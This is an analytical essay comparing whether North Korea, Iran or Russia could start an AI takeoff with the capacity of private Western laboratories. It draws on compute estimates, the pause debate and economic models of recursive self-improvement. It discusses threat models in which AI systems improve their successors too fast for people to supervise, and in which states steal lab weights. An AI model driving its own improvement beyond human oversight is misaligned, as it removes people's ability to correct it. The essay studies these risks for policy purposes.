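# Could North Korea, Iran or Russia Start an AI Takeoff? Sanctioned States Compared with Private Laboratories

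## What is the claim, and what would count as a takeoff threat?

An AI takeoff is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence in which AI systems do the research needed to improve AI, and each improved system does that research better. Some people fear that a takeoff would happen too fast for anyone to supervise, and some of them want to slow or pause AI development. A common objection is that less scrupulous developers, likely including North Korea, Iran and Russia, would carry on. One reply is that these three states lack the chips, money and people to start a takeoff, so the danger lies mainly with the private companies in Western countries that build the most advanced AI.

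An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on huge amounts of data, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference, and it also requires chips. Compute is the computing capacity used for training, experiments and inference. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and they total different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability in the world at the time. "Laboratories" are the companies that develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Sanctioned states" means North Korea, Iran and Russia. China also faces export controls on advanced chips, but the term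 excludes it because it is a serious competitor in AI.

The loop that drives a takeoff is usually called recursive self-improvement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a June 2026 warning from Anthropic that AI systems might within two years design, train and improve their own successors, with people doing less and less of the work. According to the same account, Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier for a stock-market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. The company therefore had a large financial interest in its products seeming powerful.

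Part of the loop already exists. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes current models helping researchers to tune systems, improve the training process and try out new ideas. AI R&D automation is the share of such work that AI systems do themselves. The author expects the last fifth of the progress toward dangerous capabilities to take less time than the fifth before it, but supports this with an argument and no measurements. If this is right, an actor near the frontier gets far more help from its own models than an actor well behind.

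### Starting a takeoff, owning a model, doing harm

A takeoff threat is an actor's realistic chance of starting a takeoff itself. The actor would need AI systems good enough to do useful AI research, and enough compute to run many copies of them, carry out the experiments they propose and train each successor. It would also have to surpass the most capable AI developed elsewhere. If a state automated its research and rose quickly from a low level to where OpenAI had been two years earlier, it would have narrowed the gap without advancing the most capable AI in the world.

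Obtaining a strong model is much easier than training a better one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. A ministry in Tehran could have one within hours, but it would still lack most of what it needs to improve on it.

A hacking unit might need even less to do harm with somebody else's model, perhaps only a paid account under a false name. The damage could be severe, but the unit would not have made AI more capable.

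These three things are easily confused. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, notes that a treaty did not deter North Korea from building nuclear weapons, then discusses another writer's warning that "follower labs" could build automated hacking systems on open-weight models. Both points may well be right, but neither settles whether North Korea could start a takeoff. Its nuclear record is evidence about whether it would respect an agreement on AI, and hacking with an open-weight model is harm done with a model someone else built.

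### "If we stop, a rogue state will build it"

The claim about the three states comes from the argument over pausing AI. In March 2023 some 30,000 people, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a letter asking laboratories to pause training AI systems. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users take a close interest in AI risk, held a week of debate on the idea. Its announcement, *Debate series* (2023), named David Manheim as the writer of the overview.

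In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) accepted much of the objection. He thought a company or country that stopped alone would give an advantage to "the least responsible actors". He therefore argued for an agreement among many countries and international companies. Every country would pass a law that, from 2025, banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, unless an international body had reviewed it.

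A reader asked Manheim how such rules would work on Iran, North Korea and Russia, which might build their own chip factories. The reader worried that sabotage or military strikes could miss the one project that mattered or set off a wider war. The answer, apparently Manheim's own since the question was addressed to him, was that these problems are difficult but can wait. He argued that none of the three states produces chips (he must have meant advanced ones) and that none was particularly close to the state of the art. If manufacturers built monitoring into their chips and cloud computing (capacity that customers rent over the internet) were restricted, the three would have little chance of accelerating. He added that a worldwide moratorium would weaken their motive for trying, and he found the comparison with nuclear export controls encouraging.

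That answer depends on demanding conditions. Manheim wrote in the essay that nobody had a reasonable way to monitor an agreement, let alone enforce one. Lukas Gloor, a commenter who favoured limits on compute, wrote under the essay that tamper-proof monitoring hardware did not yet exist and that its widespread use was several years away at best. The answer also assumed that the leading countries had already stopped. Only then could the problem of the three states be put off for the rest of the decade, and perhaps through the next. Even so, Manheim did not regard a moratorium as a permanent solution.

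Shortening Manheim's answer to "rogue states can't do it" leaves out its conditions. People who shorten it this way also tend to add that private laboratories are the main danger, which the answer did not claim. Manheim was explaining why one difficulty with a moratorium could wait, not ranking the sources of risk.

Rob Bensinger rejected the objection for a different reason. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he argued that, to a first approximation, it does not matter whether a pause favours the least responsible actors. He thought the outcome would be no better if a careful organisation reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) before a careless one, because he believed that neither would know how to make it safe. Anyone who accepts this can ignore the abilities of Iran or Russia when deciding whether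 the leaders should stop. Most people who raise the objection will not accept it, since they think it matters who gets there first. Bensinger also conceded that someone would pursue the work in secret if they could, and that relying purely on promises would eventually prove fatal. His pause therefore needs enforcement too, so it still matters what a determined state could do.

### The argument, step by step

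Written out in full, the claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Starting a takeoff takes frontier resources: a great many advanced chips, and the electricity, money and expertise to use them.
2. North Korea, Iran and Russia lack those resources.
3. They cannot acquire them, or make up for the lack of them, by other means such as theft, smuggling or copying.
4. Private Western laboratories have them.
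5. Therefore the main risk of a takeoff lies with those laboratories.

The case for premise 1 rests largely on compute. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls it "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Anthropic was urging democracies to protect their lead over China at the time, so it is not a neutral source. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, gives a longer list of constraints, including chip factories, electricity, elite engineers who number in the hundreds, and capital markets that may have to finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years. These constraints apply to frontier AI as companies now build it, but a takeoff might conceivably begin some other way.

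To refute premise 1, someone would have to show AI systems repeatedly improving their successors on a modest number of chips. Gloor recognized this possibility. He wrote that compute suits regulation because officials can count it and restrict access to it, and because two parties cannot use the same chip at once. Ideas have none of these properties. If a few new methods were enough to reach transformative AI on existing hardware, limits on chips would achieve much less. Gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability, raise a slower version of the same worry. Bensinger pointed out that as methods improve, an amount of compute that is very probably safe today may plausibly be unsafe tomorrow.

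Premise 2 is a factual claim about three countries. A frontier model trained in Russia would refute it, and a very large cluster of advanced chips in Iran would seriously weaken it. The absence of any such discovery is some evidence for the premise, but limited evidence, because governments hide some programmes and exaggerate others. Making advanced chips domestically looks like the least promising way for these countries to get them. The most advanced AI chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing circuits with light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for it. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts their price at about $200 million each and notes that exporting one requires a Dutch permit. PauseAI campaigns for a halt and has an interest in such choke points being real, though ASML's monopoly is not in dispute.

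Premise 3 looks like the most vulnerable of the four. A state might smuggle chips, rent compute through a front company, or steal a laboratory's weights. It might also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of that model's ability cheaply. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that AI companies are far from having security that would hold against a capable state. Even if that is right and a theft succeeds, premise 3 could still hold, because the thief might have almost no hardware to run the strong model on. The premise would be false if a sanctioned state had assembled everything a takeoff needs, or if a change in technology made the missing parts unnecessary.

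Few people dispute premise 4, but it holds only while the leading laboratories are private and the most important resources are Western. That would change if the US government took over the laboratories or if Chinese developers took the lead.

Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not follow, because they rule out only three states and leave out others, most obviously China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that several foreign powers have probably penetrated American laboratories, but singles out China as a genuine competitor because it has the talent, the energy and, for now, the access to chips. The premises support the narrower claim that a takeoff is more likely to start in a Western laboratory than in North Korea, Iran or Russia. An argument about "the main risk" must also address China, and governments that might run projects of their own.

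Capacity is also not the same as risk. A laboratory with everything it needs to start a takeoff could decide against it, or be able to keep the process under control. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", citing their data centres, frontier models and expertise, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. This gives only limited support to the claim that laboratories are the greater takeoff risk, because he ranked companies below authoritarian governments and part of his concern was their possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users, which is a different danger.

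### Would a rogue state build it or steal it?

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI Superalignment team member Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would confer a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. He warns that dictators could use it for conquest and rogue states could use it to "threaten annihilation". He thinks AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, but Trent Kannegieter (2024) objects in Lawfare that the claims about AGI's imminence rest on assumptions that need further scrutiny.

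North Korea is Aschenbrenner's most developed example. The United States government assesses that the country has a national programme to develop and produce biological weapons but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner asks what would happen if millions of superintelligences removed that limit. His question concerns the harm North Korea could do with AI it already has. The point of comparison between his argument and the claim is how North Korea would get that AI.

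He thinks Russia, Iran and North Korea could get superintelligence by stealing it from American laboratories. China is the rival he expects to build its own, because he thinks it can make good enough chips in quantity and add electricity supply faster than the United States. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, he describes the other three as capable hackers and complains that American laboratories are, on their current course, "freely sharing superintelligence with them too". He cites Google DeepMind's own security scale, which ran from 0 to 4. By his reading, keeping out a state like North Korea would take level 3, and the company admitted to being at level 0. Those ratings date from 2024, and the company's defences may have changed a great deal in the two years since.

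One of his scenarios does amount to a takeoff threat. He writes that his greatest worry is that "China or another adversary" might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, his term for a takeoff. The thief could immediately use the copy for AI research and start its own explosion, even from far behind. He argues that China could find the chips and the power, and that its engineers already know how to manage large training runs. He makes no comparable case for Iran, Russia or North Korea.

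The gap matters because, in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner expects laboratories to run their automated researchers on their inference clusters, which he thinks will probably be much larger than their training clusters. A thief without machines on a similar scale could run very few copies of the brilliant researcher it had stolen. The same difficulty applies to his millions of superintelligences working on North Korean bioweapons, because he does not say what they would run on.

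So for these three states, he disagrees with the claim almost entirely over premise 3. He gives no reason to think that they have frontier resources now or could build a frontier model unaided. He proposes much tighter security at the American laboratories, because in his account a state like North Korea gets superintelligence only after one of those laboratories has built it.

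## What does frontier AI take, and who has it?

The frontier resources in premises 1 and 4 are mainly chips, electricity, money, researchers and data. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, gives much the same list and adds code. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, but a developer that can buy finished chips or rent a data centre does not have to master most of them.

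### Chips

A developer's chips determine how fast it can train a model. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips needs roughly ten times as long for the same training run, or has to train a smaller model. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI.

Very few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced circuits and, Epoch AI reports, essentially controls an advanced packaging step that AI chips need. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the specialized memory. All of these components have been in short supply since 2023, so even a rich American company facing no legal obstacle may have to wait. IFP, a think tank worried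 about American chip sales to China, notes that the big American cloud companies complain of too little compute and growing order backlogs.

Because chips have so few suppliers, they are also the easiest of the five resources to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from the designers' revenue, analysts' estimates of volumes and prices, and Nvidia's statements about shipments. Most of its 90% intervals (ranges that Epoch thinks are 90% likely to contain the true number) span a factor of about two, which is precise enough to tell a million chips from ten thousand. Researchers and data have no comparable record of sales and prices.

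To add up different chips, Epoch divides each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, imprecise numbers, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. These speeds come from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch's newer measure accounts for both. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e totals therefore probably understate how much the newest chips add to that capacity.

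### Electricity, money, researchers and data

A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, because the servers and the building need power too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that all the AI chips sold by then would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW), about twice what New York City uses. Many countries generate far more than that in total, but it is difficult for a developer to get a large amount of power to a few sites, with enough generators, transformers and grid connections to keep the supply steady.

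OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed its computing capacity in electrical terms over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes. Over those two years its compute grew about 17 times, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Power grew less than compute because newer chips do more computation per watt, which cut OpenAI's power use from about 2 kilowatts per H100e to about 1.1. A developer limited to old chips therefore needs more electricity for the same work.

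Frontier AI is very expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Much of this money pays for data centres that other companies build. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (February 2026) projected that capital spending by Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft would exceed $600 billion for the year, up from $370 billion. The companies then raised their plans, and after their first-quarter results Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion. Some of that is not for AI, and much of the AI spending is unrelated to frontier models.

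Customers pay for a growing share of the cost of frontier AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it rent more chips and serve more customers. A sanctioned state could raise money through taxes or oil sales instead, but it would still need to find someone willing to sell it the chips.

Researchers are much harder to count, since a few very good ones may matter more than thousands of competent programmers. Companies seem to want the best ones badly. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them. But talent alone does not seem to be enough. Russia has a strong record in engineering, yet the economic historian Chris Miller calls it "a bit player in AI" in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*.

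Data is probably the easiest of the five for a latecomer to get. Anyone can copy text from the public web, and two developers can train on the same text at once. Private data is scarcer. It includes records of how customers use a product and worked examples that companies pay experts to write. Laboratories also use their own models to generate training data, which partly makes up for a shortage of data but requires more compute.

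### How much compute do the laboratories use?

Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it). OpenAI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million and DeepMind's from 1.01 to 2.55 million, so either could have had more computing power than the other.

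Laboratories rarely say which chips they have, so in *AI Chip Users* (2026) Epoch AI infers the totals from power, spending, company filings and what it knows of large data centres. Epoch gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values and uses a computer to draw from those ranges many times. It reports the median result, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch acknowledges that some of the ranges involve guesswork.

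The evidence is better for some companies than for others. Epoch estimates OpenAI's chip count from its disclosed power by assuming a mix of Nvidia models, and the reported spending implies a broadly similar number. SpaceXAI has most of its chips at two well-studied sites in Memphis, so its interval is narrow. The figure for Anthropic draws partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, which is not an ideal source because OpenAI is a competitor. But one Amazon campus in Indiana held around 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, much of it for Anthropic, and Anthropic rented much more elsewhere. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else.

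All five companies are American. Epoch believes they had the most compute of any developers in 2025 and 2026, but says its selection largely reflects how far its research has got. The selection includes no Chinese developers or government programmes.

The figures are also well out of date. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the new computing capacity sold across the industry each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so a country that held its stock of chips constant would fall further behind every quarter.

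### Renting, owning and hosting

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). DeepMind used about a third of that, and Google rented much of the rest to other companies, including DeepMind's competitors.

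Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Three of them are not among the five leading users. Summing the median estimates puts the laboratories' use at about 6.1 million H100e. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The rest of the running compute was used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, run open-weight models and do many other things.

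Premise 4 needs a small correction. The laboratories have access to frontier compute, but a handful of larger American companies own most of it, and some of those companies could probably mount a frontier effort of their own. Access to compute can also shift quickly. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, which is more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

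Private companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's count of large computing clusters. Governments and universities also added capacity, but companies added it much faster.

Chips can also serve a customer in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems can be used remotely, so their location does not show who uses them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI compute through a loophole in American export controls that lets Chinese firms rent chips through the cloud that they could not import. A sanctioned state might try the same through a front company, and a count of the chips on its territory would miss that compute.

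### What does one training run take?

The largest published estimate for a single training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. There appears to be no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, those whose weights the developers don't release. Epoch says its data on such models is limited after early 2025. Before then, the compute used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 took at least 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders cannot check this.

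An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months to do the Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 the run would take about four years, and with 1,000 about forty. Lower precision could roughly halve these times. A state with only a few thousand chips could not repeat the run at any useful speed, however good its engineers were.

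A state with enough chips for that one run would still have far fewer resources than a laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and the rest for inference for its roughly one billion users. If that split held at the end of the year, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100e for research and development. Epoch estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

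Developers use those experiments to decide what to do in the final run. Researchers try a change on a small model, compare the result with the old method, and test a few of the most promising changes at a larger scale. Most ideas fail. A developer that had only enough computing power for the final run would have to copy its methods from somebody else or guess. Automated researchers would have to test their ideas the same way.

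### Where are the chips?

The best recent figures on countries' AI compute come from Epoch AI's work on chip imports, published on 27 October 2026 and updated on 12 November. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). In an older Epoch count, from May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the AI computing clusters Epoch tracked, and China had 15%.

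Estimates of China's compute vary with what they include. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because little is public about the country's computing infrastructure. The American lead is very large on any of these counts.

These datasets contain almost nothing on the sanctioned states. Epoch AI's headline import figures give no share for Russia, Iran or North Korea, and its ownership estimates, *AI Chip Owners*, don't list them separately. Those estimates have a category for Chinese customers and put buyers outside the named groups under "Other". The data on users covers only the five American companies. Liu and Turobov profile Russia but not Iran or North Korea.

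These gaps could hide a significant amount of compute, since about 18% of new compute goes to countries other than the United States and China. One per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, about twice what OpenAI had two years earlier. Customs records may also list smuggled chips as imports to another country, or omit them. The global figures show what the leaders have and provide a standard for comparison, but premise 2 needs evidence from inside each country.

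| Resource | Amount | Date | Basis and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25–2.19 million) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI, from disclosed power; fairly good |
| Compute used by Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e (1.01–2.55 million) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI; Google's internal split is unclear |
| Compute used by Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e (0.84–1.72 million) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI; partly from a competitor's memo |
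| Compute used by Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million H100e (0.61–1.64 million) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI; Meta's internal split is unclear |
| Compute used by SpaceXAI | 0.6 million H100e (0.55–0.70 million) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI, mostly from two known sites; good |
| Electricity for OpenAI's compute | 1.9 GW | End of 2025 | Company disclosure |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $16 billion, then $50 billion planned | 2025, 2026 | Media reports, then its president's testimony |
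| Capital spending by four large technology companies | About $725 billion planned | 2026 | Company plans; not all for AI |
| Largest training run with a published estimate | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 2025 | Epoch's estimate; later runs may be much larger |
| Share of new AI compute | United States 72%, China about 10%, all others about 18% | Since 2022 | Epoch AI, from customs and production data; the last share is the remainder |
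| Elite engineers | Hundreds | 2026 | Hoover Institution paper; a rough judgement |

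## Could a takeoff start without a large stock of chips?

The leading laboratories' large stocks of chips do not by themselves prove that a takeoff needs that many. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and a secret state project would have no customers. Premise 1 depends on how much the chips contribute to research.

### Where chips enter the loop

AI systems could take over every step of AI research: proposing a change to the training method, writing the code, running the experiment and judging the result. Successful changes would go into the next model, which would then do the same research with less compute or do research that the old model could not. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an early example, in which Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training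 time by 1%.

A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between running the AI researchers, running their experiments and training each successor. The division is already shifting at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who cite this figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think the share is probably still low.

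### When does software progress speed itself up?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Progress would have to come from software, which they define as everything except hardware: training methods, model designs, data, and the tools built around a model. They wrote the report for Forethought, an organisation that researches the arrival of very advanced AI.

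They explain the idea with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

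If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. The total never exceeds eight months, however many follow. Physical limits would stop this at some point, perhaps only after enormous progress. The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as much research as the one before.

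Economists express the same idea with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in general. If A is the level of software and R is research effort, then

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. A positive β means that each further percentage improvement is harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles.

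Eth and Davidson estimated the return by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, they cited a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They looked at several other fields, made rough allowances for improvements that such studies miss, and arrived at about 1 to 4. They then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. They reluctantly put the probability of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%.

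A takeoff with a fixed stock of chips could still require a large stock. Eth and Davidson assume enough hardware to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If the project in the toy model had a hundredth of the chips, its researcher would write a hundredth of a paper a month, and the eight months would become 800 months, or nearly 67 years. The slowdown would be smaller if researchers duplicate a lot of work. With λ at 0.5, a hundredth of the research effort makes progress ten times slower rather than a hundred times. Human researchers would also help at the start. Even so, a small project with the same return to research as a large one could fall far behind, because the large one would go through the same loop much faster.

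### Do experiments hold the process back?

The toy model counts only the chips that run the AI researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as "one of the strongest objections" to a software-driven intelligence explosion. If researchers have to test their ideas in large experiments, and those experiments already use all the available chips, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

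To measure how serious this problem is, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily a laboratory can use more of one input to make up for less of another. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely replace experiments, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits progress however many researchers there are. In their model, an explosion with σ below 1 would require improvements to become easier to find as software advances. That condition would also let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion unaided, which they consider fairly implausible.

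Their data covers OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each of one company in one year. For each, they estimated research compute per employee and the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. In this version σ is 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

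They then counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. The companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

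The estimates disagree because they measure the same compute purchases in different units. Spending more on compute looks like a sensible response to lower prices when measured per operation, but like dependence on increasingly expensive experiments when measured per experiment.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments was constant, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Some of the wage data come from job postings, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

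A better dataset would help, but the answer depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson point out that better software reduces the compute any given experiment needs. They add that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the first benefit disappears because better software enlarges the frontier model and the research budget in the same proportion. A fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments also leaves their condition for an explosion unchanged. Eth and Davidson partly concede this in a footnote, saying that experiments on models the size of GPT-3 may not be very informative once the frontier is many generations ahead.

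### A project with one per cent of the chips

A worked example shows what this disagreement means for a small state. Suppose that research output is

Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and r equals (σ−1)/σ. The leader has K = L = 1 and therefore an output of 1. A follower has K = 0.01.

If r is −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5, the follower's output is 1/(50 + 0.5/L). However much labour the follower adds, its output cannot exceed 1/50, or 2%, of the leader's. If r is 0.5, which corresponds to σ = 2, the follower's output is (0.05 + 0.5√L)², which rises without limit as L increases. The follower then matches the leader's output with about 3.6 times the leader's labour.

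| Follower's research labour (leader = 1) | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.98% | 30% |
| 3.61 | 1.99% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 2% | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and no limit. Their second estimate suggests perfect dependence on experiments, which would hold the follower to 1%. The equal weights of 0.5 are a simplifying assumption, so the exact percentages matter less than whether there is a limit.

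Unlimited labour is a very generous assumption. A sanctioned state cannot hire a large part of the world's AI researchers, so it would need AI labour, which also runs on chips. If the follower has equally good software but only 1% of the leader's chips for both AI labour and research compute, its output is 1% of the leader's whatever the value of r. To supply the 3.61 times the leader's labour needed at r = 0.5, each of its chips would have to do 361 times as much research work as one of the leader's. Substituting labour for compute is very useful to a project that lacks only one of them, but a small state would lack both.

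A sanctioned state with few chips would probably have a weaker model too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises the usual growth models for treating enough poor researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If he is right, a state could not make up for a mediocre model by running it many times, even if it obtained the chips.

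### Is the loop strong enough today?

Even the laboratories may not have a loop that can sustain itself. Cunningham and his eight co-authors, nearly all economists, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In the version of their model that they test against data, it happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

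- the return to research, which they put at about 1;
- the extra research effort that comes from a more capable AI;
- the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

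When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since estimated that using Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

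The calculation is fragile. It spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, but recent points may have added much more than early ones. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a July note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the paper's co-authors who work there called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

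Experiments with AI agents give some independent support for caution. METR set six AI models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Human contributors and others had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each further 1% took very roughly 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that each AI model could spend up to $10,000 and that the models have contributed little so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples.

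This test matters for small states because its experiments need little compute. If AI agents could make steady progress on a problem like this, a state might achieve a lot with only a few chips. The agents apparently couldn't in mid-2026, though their curve in the paper comes from a single run and newer models may do better.

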